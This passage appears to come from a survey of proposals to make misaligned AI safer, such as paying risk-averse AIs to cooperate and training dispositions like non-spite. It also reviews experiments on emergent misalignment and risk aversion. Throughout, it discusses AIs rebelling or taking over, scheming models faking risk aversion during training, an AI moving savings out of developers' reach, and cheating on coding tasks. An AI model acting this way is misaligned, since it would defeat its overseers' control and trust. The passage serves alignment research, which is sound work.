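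A risk-averse AI also cares enormously about avoiding disasters, and taking over might look like the best way to prevent one. Thornley and MacAskill reply that it cares almost as much about making a disaster slightly less bad. In their example, the AI likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, each dollar buys one blue paperclip, and there is a 20% chance that 2,000 red ones appear. A successful rebellion would prevent this, so rebelling leaves a 10% chance of the full disaster. Cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of the full disaster and a 10.2% chance of one softened by 394 blue paperclips. By the AI's standards, the softened disaster is about 51 times less bad, so cooperating is equivalent to a just under 10% chance of the full disaster, and the AI cooperates.

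The reply assumes that the AI can still receive and spend its pay if there is a disaster. Wei Dai, who has long taken part in online discussions of AI risk, objected that the developers are a continuing danger to the AI, since they might stop paying it or lose its money by mistake. Over the years, this danger could add up to more than the one-time risk of an escape attempt. Thornley answered that at any moment a CARA agent mostly cares about its next \$400 or so. At \$10 a day, it will probably receive that money before anything goes wrong, while an escape attempt would put the money at risk immediately. This answer is convincing for an AI that spends its wages as they arrive. An AI with savings has much more to lose than to gain, and might well want to move its savings out of its developers' reach.

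The same fear of disaster could make an AI disobedient. An AI that cares only about human welfare, and is risk-averse about it, might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do a lot of good because it slightly raises the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. Payment helps, but only up to a point. If the AI is 90% sure that it could still collect and spend its pay after a catastrophe, it will tolerate instructions that make catastrophe about 10 times as likely. To tolerate a factor of 1,000, which is conceivable when the initial risk is very low, it would have to be more than 99.9% sure. Thornley and MacAskill say the problem isn't completely solved, and advise companies not to combine constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with the goal of maximizing welfare. They think CARA fits better with an AI that follows instructions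 within fixed limits, since the worst outcome by that AI's standards would be an egregious act of disobedience.

Finally, a clever AI would have no obvious reason to abandon its risk aversion, even though it looks silly to prefer a 51% chance of \$394 to a 50% chance of the universe. A CARA agent maximizes expected utility, so nobody can exploit it with a series of trades that each look good but together leave it worse off. The usual argument that risk-averse agents should accept favourable gambles if they will meet many of them doesn't apply either, because a CARA agent that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole set. The same holds if many copies of it face one gamble each. The AI could still lose its risk aversion in some other way, such as through further training.

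### Usefulness, warnings and rival offers

The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen, who commented on an early draft, doubted that a risk-averse AI would be much use, because an AI that effectively ran a company worth trillions of dollars would have to take some risks. Thornley replied that the AI needs to be cautious only about its own money. Most hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, and their employers design bonuses that make them bolder with the fund's money.

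Mallen's more serious objection concerns work that humans can't evaluate, such as alignment research. An AI that works for a bribe will do only as well as its employers can measure. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, added that an AI paid for a plan that people accept has a reason to tell them what they want to hear. Thornley would instead pay a basic wage whether or not people like the plan, plus a bonus if humanity survives and later judges the work to have been good. Delaying the bonus adds little to its cost. At a 10% discount rate, \$394 now is worth the same to the AI as about \$633 in five years. But the AI must trust people to pay after a period in which AI may have transformed society, and must expect that they will be able to recognize good work by then.

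Risk aversion might also take away useful warnings. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that cautious AIs would wait to rebel until nobody could stop them. The reply was that an AI revealing its misalignment for money would also be a warning, without the damage. Another critic thought the public would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a confession bought in a laboratory. Developers might also retrain a model until it stopped accepting deals, and end up with one that hid its motives better. Thornley answered that people could get the stronger warning of a failed takeover only by running a real risk that it would succeed. On balance, the critic still preferred risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones.

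If a few hundred dollars can buy an AI's cooperation, somebody else might buy it first. Thornley and MacAskill point out that an outsider can't win just by bidding more. If the AI sees a 51% chance that its developers will pay \$394 and at most a 50% chance that the outsider will pay, it stays with the developers even if the outsider offers the whole universe. But an outsider that the AI trusted slightly more than its developers would win, perhaps for very little money. Developers have a public record in their favor, and the AI must suspect that any outside offer is a test. A thief who stole the model and paid in advance might overcome both obstacles.

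Mallen concluded that risk aversion could be a good backup plan if misalignment looks very likely, the AIs have less than about an 80% chance of taking over, and developers can't pause. He would still put alignment first. Thornley agreed, and described risk aversion as a failsafe to train alongside alignment.

### Making an offer credible

Everything therefore depends on $q$. An AI has good reason to distrust an offer, because its developers control almost everything it sees and researchers often test models with invented scenarios. In 2025 Finnveden proposed three policies to deal with this:

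- Companies should never lie to an AI about deals, or test it with fake situations that closely resemble one.
- They should choose an "honesty string", a fixed piece of text that they include only when everything they tell the AI is true, and stop outside users from entering it.
- If an AI helps people at its own expense, they should compensate it when they find out, so that it doesn't regret having helped. This would apply even if someone had deceived it.

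If companies adopted such policies publicly, people would also discuss them online, and that discussion would be hard to fake and would end up in the training data of later models. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish set a partial precedent when they offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal to reveal its objections to its training and kept their main promises. But the prompt also contained false statements about how Anthropic trained Claude, and Finnveden would have liked a disclaimer.

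In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* (2025), Finnveden argues that small promises are easier to make credible. If making a real arrangement costs a company less than faking all the emails and recordings of one, the AI has some reason to believe the evidence. Large promises are much harder to make credible. Suppose people sincerely offered half of all future resources but had only a 50% chance of keeping their word, and the AI halved the offer's value again because it couldn't trust the evidence. A risk-neutral AI would then value the offer at an eighth of all future resources, which is enough to prevent a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success but not one with a 20% chance.

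Finnveden considers the case of diminishing returns "quite complicated", however. An AI that would be satisfied with a millionth of the universe might get it without any promise, because some humans would probably want to reward an AI that had helped prevent a takeover. A promise might then raise its chance of payment by only about 10 percentage points. The chance of a reward without a promise makes promises less valuable, but it also gives such an AI a reason to cooperate. Finnveden roughly estimates that an ambitious scheme, in which a company sets aside 10% of its equity to pay AIs, would remove about 1% of the risk of AI takeover, or around 0.1 percentage points.

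In 2026, Alexa Pan of the AI safety organization Redwood Research published a taxonomy of what can block these deals. Roughly, she multiplies each side's gains by how credible each side is to the other, so a generous offer can partly make up for low trust. For an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and $\alpha = 0.01$, generosity stops helping at around \$500. She thinks earlier writers worried too much about whether humans could make credible promises and too little about the other barriers. Researchers outside an AI company may have no authority to offer what its AI wants. An AI can't own property or enforce a contract, so someone could take the money back. And humans can't easily check that an AI is keeping a promise not to rebel.

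Pan therefore prefers deals that both sides can complete and verify quickly, such as an immediate payment for evidence of misalignment. She told Transformer, in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, that AIs only have to "act like they're able to make deals", so they don't need an inner life. If AIs have interests that matter morally, that is another reason to pay them.

Threatening an AI is cheaper than paying it, but Finnveden advises against threats because he fears they would lead "down a very dark road". Wei Dai asked what a risk-averse AI would do if an enemy threatened to create the things it hates. Thornley replied that developers could reward the AI for reporting the threat, and could also make small threats of their own if necessary, though he wasn't sure they would find this ethically acceptable.

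### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

Mallen's own proposal, also from 2026, is to satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, for as long as the AI isn't caught undermining its developers. Some preferences may already meet that condition, so the proposal doesn't require anyone to make the AI risk-averse. He compares such preferences to hunger, which doesn't make anyone a bad person but can drive almost anyone to steal if they have no honest way to eat.

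Suppose training has left an AI with a desire for high scores. Developers could give it nearly the maximum score on every task, with a small bonus for good work. If it wants the score to change its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), they could make that change in a copy that they never deploy. To find out how much is enough, they would offer the AI choices between a guaranteed reward and a gamble, and honour the results. An AI that already has almost everything it wants would rebel only if it were nearly certain to succeed. It might also do better work on tasks that humans can't check, because it would gain little by making bad work look good.

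This depends on what the AI wants. Mallen's worst case is an AI whose motives are 90% a desire for reward and 10% a desire for long-term power. Once developers satisfy its desire for reward, the desire for power determines most of what it does, although it would still fear losing its rewards. Training the AI to be risk-averse is meant to work in this case too, by making a small payment enough to satisfy even its desire for power, but only if training can change that desire.

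Finding out what an AI wants may also be difficult. Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a \$50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It reluctantly chose the donation in one attempt and declined to choose in the other. Both times it denied having such preferences. That could be true, or it could be what a model learns to say when it expects people to disapprove if it admitted having them.

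## Whether training can shape an AI that alignment failed to fix

Developers would have to instill all the dispositions described so far, which brings back the worry that if they can make an AI risk-averse or free of spite, they should also be able to align it.

Finnveden replies, in his article for Forethought, that some targets may be easier to train for than others. One reason to believe this is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off, so corrigibility has to work against whatever else the AI wants. A lack of spite doesn't have this problem, since an AI that wants paperclips has no need to value anyone's suffering. But Finnveden is not confident about the ranking. He lists corrigibility, a lack of spite and some desire for humans to do well by their own standards as traits that could all plausibly be common under some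 training schemes.

The reply also doesn't fully answer the objection. If alignment has failed, developers have presumably already tried the obvious fix of fine-tuning the model on examples of the behaviour they want, and it wasn't enough. Finnveden doubts that fine-tuning alone would be reliable for the backup dispositions either. These have to hold in strange future situations where humans no longer control the AI, and developers can't easily show a model such situations in training. Fine-tuning may fix the model's behaviour only in the cases they can test.

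He therefore wants researchers to study how training data, prompts and training methods shape a model's personality, then choose the training that tends to produce the right one. He starts from a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which measured inclinations that nobody had deliberately trained into language models. Finnveden would compare many more training conditions, such as training on zero-sum games alone and training on a mixture that includes cooperative games. He would also give models dilemmas in which the "nice", "cooperative" and "high-integrity" actions differ, to see which traits go together.

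As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions, test them all and deploy the best. This can only find traits that are fairly common. If one training run in ten produces a model without spite, ten runs have about a 65% chance of producing at least one, but no feasible number of runs would produce a model with human values by chance. Finnveden calls the plan "a real hail-mary effort", because the models may work out what the tests are for and fake the results, and developers could then end up choosing the model that is best at deceiving them.

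### Whether early motives last

Macé and colleagues ask what would have to be true for developers to reduce spite in an AI that ends up misaligned anyway. They consider two possibilities, using a distinction from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

If training is highly path dependent, what a model learns early affects the goal it ends up with. The model begins with rough motives that tend to earn reward, and some of these later develop into a coherent goal. By then it understands its training and behaves well so that it can pursue the goal after deployment, so developers can influence the goal only through the early motives. They would have to predict which motives a given training process produces and whether those motives lead to a more or less spiteful goal. Macé and colleagues would abandon the work if either prediction proved impossible, or if spiteful early motives never survived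 into final goals, though the second result would be good news.

With low path dependence, the order of learning doesn't matter. The result depends only on what scores best on the training objective and on the model's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that training tends to find when several would score equally well. Developers could still reduce spite by choosing a less competitive objective, even if that objective was wrong in other ways. But this works only if the AI adopts something like the objective as its own goal and keeps that goal outside training. It fails if the inductive biases favour scheming, because a schemer does well on any objective, regardless of its own goals.

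Thornley and MacAskill argue in their Forethought paper that risk aversion is an easier target than alignment. Developers often can't tell whether millions of lines of AI-written code follow their instructions, but they can calculate which gamble a risk-averse agent should choose. The AI's particular goal, such as making paperclips or staples, also doesn't matter.

Risk aversion also seems quick to learn. In a 2025 experiment that they cite, GPT-4o began making risk-averse choices after one pass through 32 examples. Training might therefore make an AI risk-averse before it has the long-term goals and the understanding of its situation that scheming requires. They concede that a scheming AI that wants vast resources would try to fake risk aversion during training and rebel afterwards. Their hope therefore depends on training the AI before it starts scheming, and on the risk aversion lasting.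 It is encouraging that 32 examples were enough, but a trait that is so easy to add may also be easy to remove.

### Traits that come in bundles

Training on one narrow behaviour can change many others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the best-known case in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

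OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) studies models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and traces the misbehavior to a pattern in their internal activity. The pattern is strongest when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Further training on just 120 examples of secure code brought the rate of misaligned answers back to zero.

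This is mostly bad news for backup plans. A training mistake in one area could produce an AI that is malicious as well as misaligned, and these plans need to prevent malice above all.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They wrote synthetic conversations that call for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, in 12 areas of life. They put these conversations into 5% of a model's reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own attempts. A comparison model had the same amount of training without them. The model trained with them did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Of the statistically significant differences, 30 were improvements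 and 3 were regressions.

The team then trained the model only on conversations about health. It still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and it avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40% of the time, up from 14%. Rewarding general helpfulness in the original mix of conversations produced no significant improvement, so the gains seem to come from rewarding good behaviour rather than from the subject matter.

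The improvement also seemed to last. When the team fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the beneficially trained model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08 points, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning, so any long course of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

This is the best evidence so far that a small amount of training can shift a model's character well beyond the situations in the training data. Corrigibility improved together with the other traits, which counts slightly against the idea that it is uniquely unnatural, although agreeing to correction in a conversation is much easier than accepting a shutdown that would defeat one's goals. But the result doesn't show that developers can instill the backup dispositions separately. Backup plans need at least one good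 trait to remain when others are missing, and if good traits come as a package, an AI that training fails to align may lack the backup dispositions too.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* aims to understand personas, which it defines as collections of correlated propensities. A model picks up a persona because its traits occur together in the text the model learns from, so training that brings out some of the traits tends to bring out the rest. The Center hopes to use these correlations where direct training is difficult. For example, developers can't easily train a model never to cheat, because they would need tasks that offer no way to cheat. Telling a model to be strictly aligned might even backfire if developers then reward mistakes they fail to notice. If an AI does end up misaligned, the Center would prefer it to be cooperative, uninterested in spreading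 through space, and indifferent to humans rather than malicious.

*A Case for Model Persona Research*, a companion post, describes several ways the agenda could fail. Strong optimization may determine an AI's propensities regardless of its starting persona, because some traits help with almost any task and enough training will always produce them. Superintelligent AIs may also have alien personas that human intuitions don't fit. The Center thinks this is unlikely to make the idea useless, but calls the research "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. It also notes that introducing a new persona robustly appears rather difficult. This is a problem if the desired character is rare in human writing, as a misaligned AI that is free of spite and content with a small salary may be.

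### From hundred-dollar gambles to astronomical ones

Risk aversion is the backup disposition that researchers have tested most directly. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues trained models on gambles with prizes of up to \$100, then tested them on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The prompts told the model to treat the dollar figures as correspondingly large amounts of resources. Each test included an option that an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and $\alpha = 0.01$ would choose, which the researchers labelled "Cooperate" in their analysis. Another option, "Rebel", offered a lower chance of a far larger prize.

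Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, cooperated in about 2% of the astronomical cases. The rate afterwards depended on the method:

- Fine-tuning on worked risk-averse answers raised it to around 70%.
- Tie training, which adds questions where two or more options are exactly equally good, did about as well.
- Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, reached 52%.
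- Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, reached 39%.

(The paper's workshop abstract gives slightly different figures, with a rise from 2.45% to 65% for fine-tuning and to 67% for tie training.) The effect also appeared in two other sizes of Qwen and in models from Google and Meta.

This is a large effect from simple methods, but even the best models still chose to rebel about a third of the time. If an AI had ten independent chances to rebel and a 70% probability of cooperating each time, it would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating all ten times. Real failures would probably cluster in certain kinds of situations, but developers would have to know which ones.

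It is also unclear what the models learned. The worked answers showed them how to apply the CARA formula, and a model that applies it correctly gets the right answer at any scale, whether or not it has any preferences. The risk aversion also partly carried over to lives saved and to a user's money. That counts as generalization, but Thornley and MacAskill want an AI to be cautious about its own resources, not about how many people it saves.

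Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train risk aversion without using the test's format, menus of numerical gambles. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of a model had a description in its prompt and acted as teacher. A second copy, without the description, learned to match the teacher's responses to open-ended situations. The team did this with twelve descriptions on each of four models, two Qwen models and two of Google's Gemma models, and compared the results with those of Zhang and colleagues' methods.

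The researchers then changed the test, for instance by hiding the decision inside a larger task or requiring the model to act through a software tool. Averaged over four altered formats, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained by the older methods. When there was no menu of options, models trained by the older methods often repeated their training template and staked everything on the gamble, which supports the suspicion that they had learned a procedure.

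On Gemma, however, the older methods matched or beat character training. The Qwen scores are also the best of twelve attempts, and the typical Qwen model absorbed the character much less fully than the typical Gemma model. The larger Gemma model overcorrected, turning down favourable gambles in every case designed to test for overcorrection.

Character training also had side effects. A preference for immediate over delayed reward rose in all four models. An AI with short horizons might be less interested in taking over the world, but it would also care less about a bonus paid only after humanity has survived, which is how Thornley would pay for work that people can't yet judge. Agreement with evidential decision theory fell somewhat in all four models. Dhoot and colleagues think this drop fits with risk aversion, but evidential decision theory is on Finnveden's list of desirable dispositions,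 so training for one item on the list may make another less likely.

### How cautious current models are

Without special training, current models are far from the target. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between a fixed sum and a gamble with an even chance of two prizes, and varied the sum to find where each model switched. The risk premium is how far the switching point lies below the gamble's average value. When the average was \$10 million, the premium was about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 24% for Claude Sonnet 5.

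That gamble paid \$5 million or \$15 million, so the four models wanted roughly \$7.6–9.2 million to give it up. A CARA agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ would settle for about \$5,000,069. If the gamble paid \$20 million or nothing, which has the same average, the agent would value it at

$$-\frac{1}{0.01}\ln\left(\frac{1 + e^{-200{,}000}}{2}\right) \approx \$69$$

The four models became more cautious in percentage terms as the stakes rose, but much more slowly than a CARA agent would, since a CARA agent has the same $\alpha$ at every scale. Claude Opus 5 had a premium of about 5% when the average was \$10, which fits an $\alpha$ of about 0.04, but its answers at \$10 million fit an $\alpha$ of about 0.0000001. If $\alpha$ keeps falling as the prizes grow, there may be no affordable payment that outweighs a chance at the universe.

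Newer models are also generally closer to risk-neutral. GPT-4.1 valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an invented currency) at 7.57, while GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which is as close to the neutral value of 10 as the test could distinguish. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate the average payoff and choose the larger number. If better training pushes most models towards this habit, optimization could be setting a propensity regardless of persona, as the Center on Long-Term Risk fears. But Claude Opus 5 is an exception, so the trend isn't inevitable.

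*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion across 50 language models. That caution could be a useful backup, but if it depends on alignment training succeeding, it may be missing when a backup is needed.

An AI can appear risk-averse simply because it doesn't value what it could win. In one scenario, Claude Opus 5 could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10 that way. It chose the guaranteed 14 and explained that it didn't value independence for its own sake. A misaligned AI that did want independence might well have gambled.

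### What a schemer would answer

None of these experiments involved a model known to be scheming. The bank accounts in the prompts were imaginary, and no model gained or lost anything by its answer. A scheming AI would have a strong reason to give the cautious answer, because its developers would retrain it if it didn't. Even a perfect score would therefore not distinguish a risk-averse AI from one that is pretending to be risk-averse while it waits for a better opportunity.

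Thornley and MacAskill suggest using real money. Developers would offer an AI a choice between, for example, \$4 for certain and an even chance of \$10, run the gamble if the AI chose it, and let the AI spend its winnings. Faking its preferences would then cost the AI money, but only a few dollars, which an AI that hoped to control the universe would willingly give up. Larger prizes would make a better test, but nobody can safely test an AI by offering it a real chance of taking over the world.

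In most of the tests, the model was also told how likely each outcome was, in numbers or in words such as "likely". A real AI would have to estimate how likely a rebellion was to succeed and how likely humans were to pay. A perfectly risk-averse AI that overestimated its own chances could still rebel.

In an online discussion of the Forethought paper, a commenter doubted that techniques like today's could make risk aversion carry over to superintelligence. The reply was that nobody could be sure, but the chances were high enough to justify trying, and somewhat higher for weaker AIs.
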